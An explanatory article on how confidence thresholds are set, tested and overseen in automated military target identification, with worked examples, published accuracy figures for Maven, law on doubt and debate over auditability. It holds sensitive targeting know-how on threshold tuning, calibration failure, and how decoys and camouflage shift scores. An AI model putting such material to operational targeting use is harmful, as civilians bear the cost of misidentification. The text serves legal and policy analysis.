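# Confidence thresholds, human oversight and audit records in automated target identification

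## What confidence thresholds and targeting records are

Automated target identification is the use of software to pick out people and objects that an armed force may want to attack, based on sensor data or other intelligence. The software typically gives each candidate a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Someone must set the confidence threshold, which is the minimum score required for further action. If a candidate's score reaches the threshold, a weapon may fire or the candidate may go to an officer for a decision. The software drops candidates that score lower.

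Weapons had thresholds before machine learning. In an anti-personnel mine, a spring sets the threshold. A 2019 paper by Article 36, a British non-profit organisation, describes a common type that explodes under more than 10 kilograms and an anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150. Weight serves as a proxy for "soldier" or "vehicle", so a farmer can set off an anti-personnel mine as easily as a soldier can. The features that a system treats as marking a target are its target profile, and every weapon that finds its own targets has one. With machine learning, the profile can be a pattern learned from thousands of examples, and the score expresses how closely a candidate matches it.

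### One identification, step by step

Suppose a drone films a road, using software trained on labelled pictures to recognise tanks. The figures in this example are invented.

1. The camera delivers a frame, which to the software is a grid of brightness and colour values. Other systems start from radar returns, heat, sound or telephone data.
2. The software detects an object, which means only that it marks a region of the frame as containing something of interest.
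3. It classifies the object by comparing the pattern in that region with the categories it has learned, such as tank, lorry and bus.
4. It attaches a score to the best match: "tank", 0.87.
5. It compares the score with the threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, the candidate passes. If it is 0.90, the same candidate fails, though nothing on the road has changed.
6. An autonomous weapon then attacks, provided its other conditions hold, such as the limits of its search area. A decision-support system puts the marked object on somebody's screen. If the candidate has failed, the software rejects it, and in many designs no person ever learns that it was there.

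A designer can also set two thresholds, so that the software accepts scores above the higher one, rejects scores below the lower one and refers the rest to a person.

Soldiers call the sequence from detection to attack the "kill chain". Older weapons followed much the same sequence with simpler matching. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes the American versions in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The weapon's computer compared what its sensors picked up with a library of approved targets and did not attack if it found no match.

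The software can produce a false positive, identifying something as a lawful target when it is not, or a false negative, failing to identify a real target. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Article 36 found the same trade-off in target profiles. A very narrow profile misses real targets whose sensor data do not match it closely enough, while a crude one includes things that nobody intended to strike.

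Judging a threshold requires three more terms. Precision is the share of identified targets that are real targets. The base rate is the share of real targets among everything the system examines, which may be tiny on an ordinary road. Calibration is the match between scores and outcomes. In a calibrated system, nine in ten of the identifications scored 0.9 are correct. Without calibration, the 0.87 in the example may still be useful for ranking candidates, but it cannot be read as an 87 per cent chance that the identification is correct.

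An engineer testing a classifier usually counts a result as correct if the label fits the object, but a correct label does not make the object a lawful target. For example, software may correctly recognise an army lorry that the law protects because it is carrying wounded soldiers.

### Weapons that attack and software that proposes

To identify something is to conclude what it is, to select it is to choose it for attack, and to engage it is to use force against it. Official definitions do not always distinguish these steps. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, defines target selection as the identification of a target "for engagement", which makes identification part of selection (DoD, 2023). A June 2026 draft by the chair of the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons lists identifying, selecting and engaging as three functions.

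The difference matters because selection can be a long process. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the steps in NATO's procedure for planned attacks. Staff locate and describe candidates, check the intelligence behind them, review whether each is a lawful military objective, and rank the approved ones. Just before the attack, the crew must still confirm that the object in front of them is the target on the list. A weapon that matches objects against a profile takes over only the last part of this procedure. It finds a particular object after people have chosen the category to search for, such as enemy armoured vehicles. Sari concludes that even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, neither identification nor selection is wholly automated.

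DoD calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. One example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships. According to the U.S. Navy, it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages incoming missiles and aircraft on its own, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Sari points out that militaries have so far mostly used such systems against targets that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. Their record is therefore limited evidence of how a similar weapon would perform in a town.

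A decision-support system proposes, ranks or describes targets and leaves the attack to people. The American example is Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied image recognition to drone footage. According to Lawfare, early users saw Maven's detections in the software they already used to watch the video, until Palantir built the dedicated platform that became Maven Smart System. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Washington think tank CSIS, described it to Al-Monitor (2026) as "essentially an overlay" that combines sensor data, satellite imagery and intelligence on troops. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. "Help" is a broad term here, and the figure does not show how many of those targets the software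 itself picked out.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to an attack only if someone believes it and acts on it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) draws this contrast and adds that decision-support software also affects judgement earlier, by influencing which potential targets its users see and concentrate on. A confidence threshold set inside the software is one way this happens.

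The boundary depends on how people use the equipment as well as on how engineers built it. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of Patriot, the American air-defence missile system. The same hardware can run in manual mode, where the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected, or in "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages the target independently.

### Where the person stands

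In some systems, the software waits for a person to approve each attack. Writers on the subject call this having a human "in the loop", and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates it with what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon, one meant to engage only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under the Pentagon's definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril show how much depends on how a weapon is used. By Just Security's account, they can carry out a whole mission alone, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each potential target. When a person must approve every attack the software suggests, the confidence threshold determines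 which suggestions that person sees.

A person can instead watch the system work and keep a veto, an arrangement known as "on the loop". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes Phalanx as running automatically "while providing for manual override". Work explains that navies and armies adopted such automatic modes for missile and air raids too large for human operators to handle. In this arrangement, the threshold determines what the system will fire at if the operator does nothing.

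People can also make all the decisions before launch, setting the types of target, the area, the duration and the threshold within which the weapon then operates. Work describes an American prototype, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy whatever matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared that the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have added cost and created a new weakness for an enemy to exploit.

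An armed force may combine these arrangements, and US policy does not require any one of them. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Work stresses that this does not require a human in or on the loop throughout an engagement. The definitions here come from the directive's 2023 text. Just Security reports that a 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

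### Logs, traces, audits and explanations

Suppose the drone misidentified a bus as a tank, and investigators arrive afterwards. Four different things would help the investigators, but people often use the terms for them interchangeably.

A log is a record of events made as they happen. It might show that the software received a frame at 14:02, labelled an object "tank" with a confidence score of 0.87 and compared that score with a threshold of 0.80, and that an operator pressed "approve" six seconds later. A good log covers what the users did as well as what the system received, computed and did.

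Traceability is the ability to trace the attack back to the software version, the data that trained it, the person who set the threshold at 0.80 and the order they acted under. Much of this information is outside the attack log, in the files of developers and headquarters, and someone must have kept the links between them. A Pentagon instruction of August 2026 gives a practical example of the requirement, though it covers AI-assisted software development rather than targeting. Under the instruction, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, software teams are to keep "a record of models, versions, and significant datasets" so that others can trace the AI-driven components.

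A decision is auditable if someone who was not involved in it can check from records whether it was properly made. The records must survive, the outsider must have access to them, and there must be a rule to check them against. Even a complete log does not make a decision auditable if the unit deletes it after a week or if only the unit may read it. The same Pentagon instruction addresses access separately, requiring the AI services it approves for proprietary development to let designated authorities audit and monitor their use.

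Explainability is the ability to say why a system produced a particular output. The log in the example shows that the score was 0.87, but not whether the software responded to the shape of the vehicle, its shadow or the mud on its roof. Investigators could therefore have a perfect log of the bus attack without knowing why the software classified the bus as a tank. Blanchard and Bruun describe this opacity as the "black box" problem and connect it with a shortage of methods for working out when and how such systems may fail.

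### The rules on doubt and verification

Three provisions of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, bear directly on identification.

Article 50(1) concerns people. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, an attacker must consider that person to be one.

Article 52(3) concerns objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, a house or a school. If there is doubt whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, an attacker must presume that it is not.

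Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military ones, and not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection. Sari notes that this duty is also a rule of customary law, and that verification must come before any judgement about whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, because that judgement presupposes a military target.

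These treaty provisions set no percentage at which doubt ends and no score that counts as verification, and it is disputed whether a confidence score can serve either purpose. Yet software that acts on a score needs a threshold, so someone has to choose one. In the example it was 0.80, and an engineer, a commander or a contractor could have chosen it months before the drone flew or that same morning. This raises the question of who sets the threshold and who supervises it once the system is in use. Another question is whether a human or a machine leaves the better record after an attack. An officer who mistakes a bus for a tank may leave a radio transcript, a report and a memory of what the vehicle looked like, while software may leave the image frame, the score and the time to the second.

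## How a threshold is chosen and tested

A higher confidence threshold means fewer buses are hit by mistake but more tanks are missed. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides, knowingly or not, how many missed tanks are acceptable to avoid hitting one bus. Decision theory has a standard rule for turning that judgment into a threshold.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a candidate is a lawful target. Call the loss from attacking something that is not a lawful target L_wrong, and the loss from letting a real target go L_miss. An attack turns out to be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_wrong. Holding fire turns out to be wrong with probability p, so its expected loss is p × L_miss. Attacking is the better choice only if

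(1 − p) × L_wrong < p × L_miss

which rearranges to

p > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_miss)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If they are equal, the threshold is 0.5. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) gives the same figure for users who only want as many correct decisions as possible. If a wrongful attack counts nine times as heavily as a missed target, p must exceed 0.9, and if it counts 99 times as heavily, p must exceed 0.99. The ratio can also be worked out from the threshold, so a commander who accepts a threshold of 0.80 is treating a wrongful attack as four times as bad as a miss.

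The p in this rule is the probability that the target is lawful, which is a stricter condition than a correct label. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, an engineer would still count the detection as correct, because there was a vehicle there.

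A usable p therefore has to combine at least two probabilities. Suppose the label "army lorry" is right 95 per cent of the time, and nine in ten army lorries in the area are lawful targets. Then p is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. The 0.9 has to come from other intelligence. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that manages Maven's computer vision, made a similar point. He told Defense One (2025) that "you need to have layers" to tell a combatant from a non-combatant.

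The ratio of losses is even harder to obtain, because no test produces it. It compares the deaths of the people on a bus with what the tank would have done had it driven on. Muric and Minton leave the user to set these losses. Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, makes a similar point by quoting a 2022 paper by Goldfarb and Lindsay, which says that specifying the goal "ultimately relies on human judgment about what exactly should be maximized or minimized". Someone with authority over the use of force has to supply the ratio and be ready to defend it. There is a separate dispute over whether the law on doubt lets anyone express the answer as a ratio at all.

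One ratio will not fit every attack, either. The harm from mistakenly striking a bus depends on whether it carries forty people or only its driver, and the harm from missing a tank depends on whether it is shelling a village or abandoned in a field. Bank fraud detection has a milder version of this problem. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) reports errors by the money at stake as well as by number, because even a few errors can involve large sums.

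An engineer can also set the cost ratio without realising it. Developers often tune classifiers for the best F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real targets found. Muric and Minton point out that, with calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 equals half the F1 achieved, so it never exceeds 0.5. If the best F1 is 0.8, the threshold is 0.4. By the cost rule, that threshold implies that a wrongful attack is only two-thirds as bad as a missed target, which no armed force is likely to defend in public.

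Downey argues that people can too easily change threshold values to widen the class of targets. In Gaza, he says, people who intervened in the Israeli software's output seem to have expanded the definition of a target more than they questioned it. His account of Gaza is second-hand, drawn from the journalist Yuval Abraham's interviews with Israeli intelligence personnel. Whether or not that account is accurate, lowering a threshold immediately produces more targets without any new information about them.

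### A thousand vehicles on a road

Suppose the software monitors 1,000 vehicles, of which 980 are civilian and 20 are military. For simplicity, assume that all 20 military vehicles are lawful targets. The designer is considering three thresholds. The figures are invented, and the fractions are averages over many such roads.

| Threshold | Military vehicles detected | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Military vehicles missed | Precision |
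|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 (95%) | 49 (5%) | 1 | 28% |
| Middle | 14 (70%) | 4.9 (0.5%) | 6 | 74% |
| High | 8 (40%) | 0.49 (0.05%) | 12 | 94% |

At the low threshold the software correctly classifies 19 military and 931 civilian vehicles, or 950 of the 1,000. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this as 95 per cent accuracy, although nearly three-quarters of the vehicles the software flags are civilian. Software that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate, because 980 of the vehicles are civilian.

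Precision is an average over all the candidates that pass a threshold, so it understates the error rate among those added by lowering it. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 6 military vehicles and 4.4 civilian ones, so about 58 per cent of the additions are real targets. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 5 military vehicles and 44 civilian ones, so about 10 per cent are real targets. The cost rule applies to these marginal candidates, which pass at one setting but fail at the next one up.

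The next table applies the rule to the whole road. It counts each missed target as a loss of 1 and each wrongful attack as a loss of 1, 9 or 99, and assumes the weapon attacks everything the software flags.

| Weight of a wrongful attack | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold | No attacks at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 9 | 442 | 50.1 | 16.4 | 20 |
| 99 | 4,852 | 491 | 60.5 | 20 |

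If a wrongful attack and a missed target count equally, the middle threshold is best. If a wrongful attack counts nine times as much, the high threshold is best. At 99 times as much, the best of the four choices is to attack nothing, because that ratio requires 99 per cent precision and even the high threshold reaches only 94 per cent. The high threshold breaks even with attacking nothing at a ratio of about 16. Anyone who gives wrongful attacks more weight than that needs a stricter setting, a better sensor or a different way of attacking. The software's designers cannot decide which weighting should apply.

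The figures so far assume 20 military vehicles in the thousand. If only 2 are military and the software's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, precision falls to about 4 per cent at the low threshold, 22 per cent at the middle one and 62 per cent at the high one. This happens because there are fewer real targets to find and about as many civilian vehicles to mistake for them. On a test range with 200 military vehicles in the thousand, precision at the high threshold rises to 99.5 per cent. The same software can therefore have excellent precision on a test range and poor precision on a country road where few vehicles are military.

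### Calibration and how it fails

The cost rule works only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the probability that an identification is correct. Testers measure calibration by running the software on images whose contents they already know. They sort the identifications into bands by score, such as 0.85 to 0.95, and compare the average score in each band with the share that proved correct. If 200 identifications in a band average 0.90, about 180 should be correct. If only 140 are, the scores in that band are on average 20 percentage points too high.

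Engineers can correct a gap between a system's confidence scores and how often it is right. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this continuously for civilian systems such as data-labelling software. The method learns a series of steps that convert raw scores into the frequency of correct decisions observed so far, and it never gives a higher raw score a lower corrected one. The score bands that matter most for a weapon are the hardest to correct this way, because fifty test cases in a band are too few to distinguish one error in a hundred (0.99) from three (0.97).

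A correction also holds only for conditions like those in the test. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a failure that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described in 2021. Developers first gave an experimental target-recognition program slanting views of a single surface-to-surface missile, taken by one sensor. They then gave it data from another sensor, collected from almost straight above in a search for several missiles. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data.

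A commander who had set a threshold of 0.90 for that program would have expected one identification in ten to be wrong, but three in four would have been. By the cost rule, acting on a 25 per cent chance that an identification is correct means treating a wrongful attack as a third as bad as a missed target. Simpson's figures were rounded, came from a talk and covered only one experimental program. They are still valuable because armed forces rarely disclose a system's confidence and accuracy together.

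Such failures happen because the software has learned which patterns of pixels went with "missile" in its training pictures. A new camera angle, snow on a hull or a net over a gun changes the pixels, but the formula that turns a match into a score stays the same. Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are much harder to collect than the pictures of pedestrians that developers of driverless cars need. According to the article on Simpson's test, researchers increasingly make up the shortage with artificial pictures.

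An enemy will camouflage real targets, which lowers their scores, and deploy decoys, which score high if they are convincing. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He thought the technology suited large offensives, in which vehicles move in the open.

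Calibration can fail even when every vehicle looks just as it did in testing, because the share of military vehicles can change. Suppose that a score of 0.90 was right nine times in ten, or odds of 9 to 1, on a road where 20 in every 1,000 vehicles were military. The odds that a random vehicle on that road was military were 20 to 980, so the score multiplied them by 441. On a road where 2 in every 1,000 vehicles are military, the starting odds are 2 to 998. Multiplying them by 441 gives about 0.88 to 1, so a score of 0.90 now means a probability of 47 per cent. A score of 0.99 means about 91 per cent. Testers could correct for this if they knew the new base rate, but nobody usually knows it for an unfamiliar road in wartime.

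Deng proves a general version of the problem for fraud software. Two situations can match in every past result and every current score, yet the software's current decisions could all be right in one and all wrong in the other. Old test results therefore cannot establish today's error rate without an assumption about how fast conditions change. Deng requires the organisation to declare that assumption before it sees the errors. If the limit is 1 per cent, the allowance for change is 0.1 percentage points a month and the evidence is four months old on average, the error rate in the test must be no more than 0.6 per cent. Deng's case concerns card payments and cryptocurrency transfers, where conditions change gradually. Conditions on a front line can change overnight, which makes any such allowance harder to justify.

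### The published figures for Maven

The most often quoted accuracy figures for a military system are for Maven's computer vision. The software scored about 60 per cent, or under 30 per cent in bad conditions, and human analysts scored 84 per cent. Military Times repeated these figures in the present tense during the 2026 war in Iran, crediting Pentagon data that Bloomberg had published in 2024. The figures are at least two years old, and they have changed as writers repeated them.

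*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that the 60 and 84 per cent came from tests, and that the people were analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, the army formation that pioneered Maven's use in targeting. An account carried by Nordot says the task was to recognise a tank and that the software's rate fell as low as 30 per cent in snow. Military Times reports that the rate dropped below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) links the same low figure to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. The newsletter summary, however, says the training data concentrated on deserts and that success fell elsewhere. Both could be true if a sandstorm makes a desert look unlike those in the training pictures, but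 none of these accounts confirms this.

More importantly, the retellings do not specify what the 60 per cent counts. If it is the share of real tanks that the software recognised, it corresponds to the detection column in the first table above and does not measure false positives. The retellings also omit the threshold and the base rate, so a reader cannot work out from them how often a Maven detection was wrong.

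Two accounts of Maven's first months differ sharply on how well it performed. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, credits Defense One with the report that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes an early deployment in Somalia in which more than half of the detections were wrong. The special operators there disconnected the software at first, although it later spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. The two figures come from different places and may measure different things. As the low threshold in the example showed, a system can classify most objects correctly while most of its alerts are false.

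No newer figure appears to be public. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with "high accuracy", and *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, treats computer vision for imagery as technically mature and blames institutions for holding on to human workflows. Whitworth's claims in 2025 were about speed. He told an industry conference that one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). Shabibi, writing in November 2026, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The software has very probably improved since the Bloomberg tests, because computer vision has advanced quickly, but outsiders cannot tell by how much or in what weather.

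NGA does at least have a scheme that could be used to record a newer figure. In 2024, it launched a pilot to accredit computer-vision models (DefenseScoop, 2024). The pilot has formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, which summarises what a model is for and how it performed, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. NGA has accredited two models, one of them within Maven.

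### Referring doubtful cases to a person

According to CSIS, Maven's detections go to people, who can correct the labels. In a system with two thresholds, software decides the cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a person reviews only those in between. The research on where to set the two thresholds is civilian, covering record matching, fraud detection, data labelling and the screening of chatbot requests. Its results apply to weapons only to the extent that its assumptions hold there.

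Muric and Minton start from a fixed number of reviews and ask which cases should get them. If both kinds of error count equally, software acting alone on a case with score p will be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A perfect reviewer removes that risk, which is greatest at 0.5, so the reviews should go to the cases with scores nearest 0.5. They then simulated 10,000 cases at a time with 900 pairs of thresholds. Lowering the bottom threshold found more true positives, while moving the top one had little effect. This is because their formula assumes the reviewer never errs, so a real target above the bottom threshold counts as found whether the software or the reviewer accepts it. In a weapon, the purpose of the top threshold is to limit false positives, which they count separately.

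Unequal losses change which cases should go to a reviewer. If the software acts alone, its expected loss is the smaller of p × L_miss and (1 − p) × L_wrong, which peaks at the threshold set by the cost rule. When L_wrong is 99 times L_miss, review is therefore most valuable for a case scored 0.99. If the loss from a review is one-twentieth of the loss from a missed target, every case scored between 0.05 and about 0.9995 should go to a reviewer, and the software should almost never attack alone.

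On the road with 1,000 vehicles, a designer might use both the high and the low threshold. The software would then accept about 8 vehicles above the high threshold by itself, nearly all of them military, and drop 932 below the low one, one of them military. It would refer the remaining 60 or so, 11 of them military, to a human reviewer. A perfect reviewer would raise the number of targets found from 8 to 19 without adding any wrongful attacks. A reviewer who wrongly approved one in ten of the 48 or so civilian vehicles would add almost five wrongful attacks, ten times as many as the software would make alone at the high threshold. The formulas don't account for how reviewers behave under pressure, which has to be measured.

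Matviyuk's company and every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Military Times reserve the final decision to strike for an operator. In the two-threshold scheme, this means no score is high enough to pass the top threshold, and only the bottom one has any effect. That protects against the software's confident errors, but it makes operators' capacity to review targets the limiting factor. Whitworth spoke in 2025 of Army leaders who wanted units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions with Maven's help. Airwars reports 1,000 an hour as something Maven can already do, whereas Breaking Defense quotes the number as an aim. At 1,000 an hour, one person would have 3.6 seconds for each decision.

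Researchers use the term "selective prediction" for software that can withhold an answer. They measure its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its risk, which is the error rate among those answers. A stricter threshold usually lowers both.

Gibbs and colleagues go further by adjusting the threshold as errors are found. Their simplest method sends every case below the threshold to an expert and spot-checks a random share of those above it. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold sharply, because it probably represents many unchecked errors. An error found among the cases below the threshold lowers it slightly. With a 5 per cent spot-check rate and a target of letting no more than a tenth of all errors go undetected, each increase is 170 times the size of each decrease. They prove that the share of undetected errors settles at the target, whatever the data look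 like.

A targeting system would struggle to meet the proof's conditions. The expert has to catch every error, and the guarantee tightens only as errors accumulate. With a typical small step size of 0.01 and the same spot-check rate, it takes 1,200 errors to bring the share within ten percentage points of the target. Gibbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee may be weak when errors are rare. With decision-support software, a spot check can happen before anyone fires, but when an autonomous weapon's confidence is above its threshold, the check comes after the attack.

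### How much a clean test proves

A test with no errors only puts an upper limit on the likely error rate. If the true error rate is e, the chance of no errors in 300 independent trials is (1 − e)³⁰⁰, which is just under 5 per cent when e is 1 per cent. So after 300 trials without an error, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. The bound that Deng uses for fraud gives the same answer.

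If n trials produce no errors, they rule out error rates above roughly 3/n. Ruling out rates above one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and ruling out rates above one in ten thousand takes about 30,000. In the road example, the high threshold wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of civilian vehicles. To show that the rate is no higher, testers would have to run about 6,000 civilian vehicles past the sensor without a false alarm. One error in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1 per cent to nearly 1.6 per cent.

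One per cent of the targets in a modern air campaign can be more than 130. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. That count covers all targets, however the military found them, so the figure only indicates scale.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred frames from one flight over one parked tank are closer to a single trial, because whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause it in the next. The trials must also resemble the place where the weapon will operate, or the bound will apply only to the test range.

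Choosing the threshold on the same test used to verify it weakens the result further. A team that tries three thresholds and keeps the one with no errors has had three chances to pass by luck. One remedy, which Deng also applies, is to divide the permitted chance of wrongly certifying a threshold among all the thresholds tried. With three thresholds, the number of error-free trials needed to support a 1 per cent bound rises from 300 to about 410. If a developer tries hundreds of thresholds and reports only the best, without disclosing the rest, the claim is much weaker than it appears.

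### Who can fix the number

The developer usually sets the first threshold, as a default. Developers know which pictures the software was trained on, how its raw scores behave and which conditions its data did not cover, but they do not know which road the drone will watch, how many buses use it or how important the mission is. They may well have chosen the default to maximize F1.

Testers know the error rates at each threshold setting and the number of trials used to measure them. A tester could tell a commander that, at the high threshold, the system wrongly flags at most one civilian vehicle in 2,000 in clear weather on a particular test range. Estimating the number of wrongful attacks from that figure requires the base rate in the area of operations, which intelligence staff are responsible for estimating.

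A commander is better placed than either to supply the ratio of losses. The commander knows what a missed target might go on to do and what other means of attack are available, and may also know who lives along the road. The commander is also responsible for the strike. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at US Central Command, told a CSIS panel that a commander will answer for a strike, "not a machine or a software engineer", Military Times reported. But a commander who sees "0.90" on the screen cannot tell from it whether the probability is nine in ten, one in two or one in four.

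Operators have the most recent information. They can see that it has started to snow, or that apparent tanks have not moved for three days and may be plywood decoys. Their workload also gives them a reason to raise or lower the threshold, regardless of how serious false positives and missed targets are relative to each other. Unless the system shows them rejected candidates, they learn about its false positives but not the targets it missed.

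Deng's fraud framework separates these contributions. The people who own the risk set the error limits, the level of statistical confidence and the allowance for change. Operations staff supply the score bands, the checking rate and the workload limit. The evaluation then shows which score ranges the evidence supports, and human reviewers keep all other cases. Deng treats a high score as a reason to consider automation, but never as permission for it. In targeting, a commander or a higher authority would state the tolerable rate of wrongful attacks, and testers would work out which threshold meets it under named conditions. Permission to automate would lapse if those conditions no longer held.

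CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes the American army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which the 18th Airborne Corps refined Maven Smart System. Developers, technicians, testers and evaluators work alongside the soldiers, going from simple simulations to live fire, and they practise narrowing a list of candidates down to lawful targets. Because the live rounds are fired at practice targets, the exercises can show a commander how the software behaves on the range, but not how often it would wrongly identify an enemy's decoy or a farmer's lorry as a target.

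## The case that machine identification is easier to control and audit

Some roboticists and lawyers think that software is easier than a person to control before an attack and easier to investigate after one. They point out that software needs an explicit threshold and applies it the same way every time. An officer who orders an attack on what looks like a tank also applies a threshold, but nobody has asked him how sure he must be, and he probably could not give a number. Software can also record its actions as they happen, and investigators can run it again. Most of these roboticists and lawyers were arguing more broadly that autonomous weapons could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

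### What its defenders claim, and what exists

The best-known defender of this view is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he argued that armed robots could hold fire when an identification was uncertain, because they have no life to protect, and that they would not act from anger or fear. He hoped to build such robots, but his laboratory, which had some US Army funding, had tested a prototype only in simulation. He thought robots would outdo soldiers eventually, "but not soon and not easily".

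The Geneva law professor Marco Sassòli argued in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014) that autonomous weapons may improve respect for the law if they can one day perceive the information the law requires and apply the law to it, and if their makers can stop them from doing anything unintended. He wrote that no weapon at the time could select and attack targets by itself in an open, changing environment.

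Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, expect autonomous weapons to outperform soldiers eventually in at least some kinds of combat, but acknowledge that nobody has systematically compared the two. They propose listing the mental tasks that each legal rule requires, measuring how well machines and soldiers perform them, and estimating how far each could improve. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. He thinks machines may outperform soldiers soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a dense city.

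Current practice is much narrower than these hopes. Armed forces still use autonomous weapons mostly against military equipment away from civilians, often under human supervision, though the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) warns that these limits are loosening. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, himself a critic, concedes in *Robots and respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than other critics have admitted, but he still objects to such targeting.

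The gains in oversight promised for decision-support systems are also mostly proposals. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks suggests using AI to challenge targeting recommendations as they come in, testing them against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System, sells targeting software, so it has a financial interest in any assurance it gives about control and records. Heller agrees with his critics that optimistic predictions about these weapons almost always come from companies with money at stake, and says states must not leave the legal review of a weapon to those companies.

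The case is also strongest when it covers only identification. A parliamentary text published by the Italian Chamber of Deputies accepts that well-designed autonomous weapons could distinguish military from civilian targets, but maintains that only a human can judge whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate. Sassòli goes further, arguing that targeting decisions involve no subjective value judgements that a machine could not make. Someone who rejects Sassòli's view can still think that a machine's identifications are easier to check than a soldier's.

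### A tolerance for error that someone has to state

When a commander raises the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, every weapon with that setting immediately rejects candidates that score in between, whereas soldiers told to be more careful each decide what that means. After an attack on a bus, an inquiry can ask why the threshold was 0.80 and whether anyone would defend the relative weight it gave to mistaken attacks and missed targets. An officer who fired on his own judgement can answer that he was sure, and an inquiry has little to test that against.

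Commanders can set other limits just as explicitly. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher think a force could lawfully use a weapon that cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants if it operates where there are no civilians and its range or programming keeps it there. Arguably it also needs a time limit, since few places stay empty of civilians indefinitely. Trabucco and Heller take a further restriction from Sassòli, under which the weapon may attack only categories that are "without question, targetable". This would make the weapon less useful, but the commander would have decided in advance not to attack doubtful targets.

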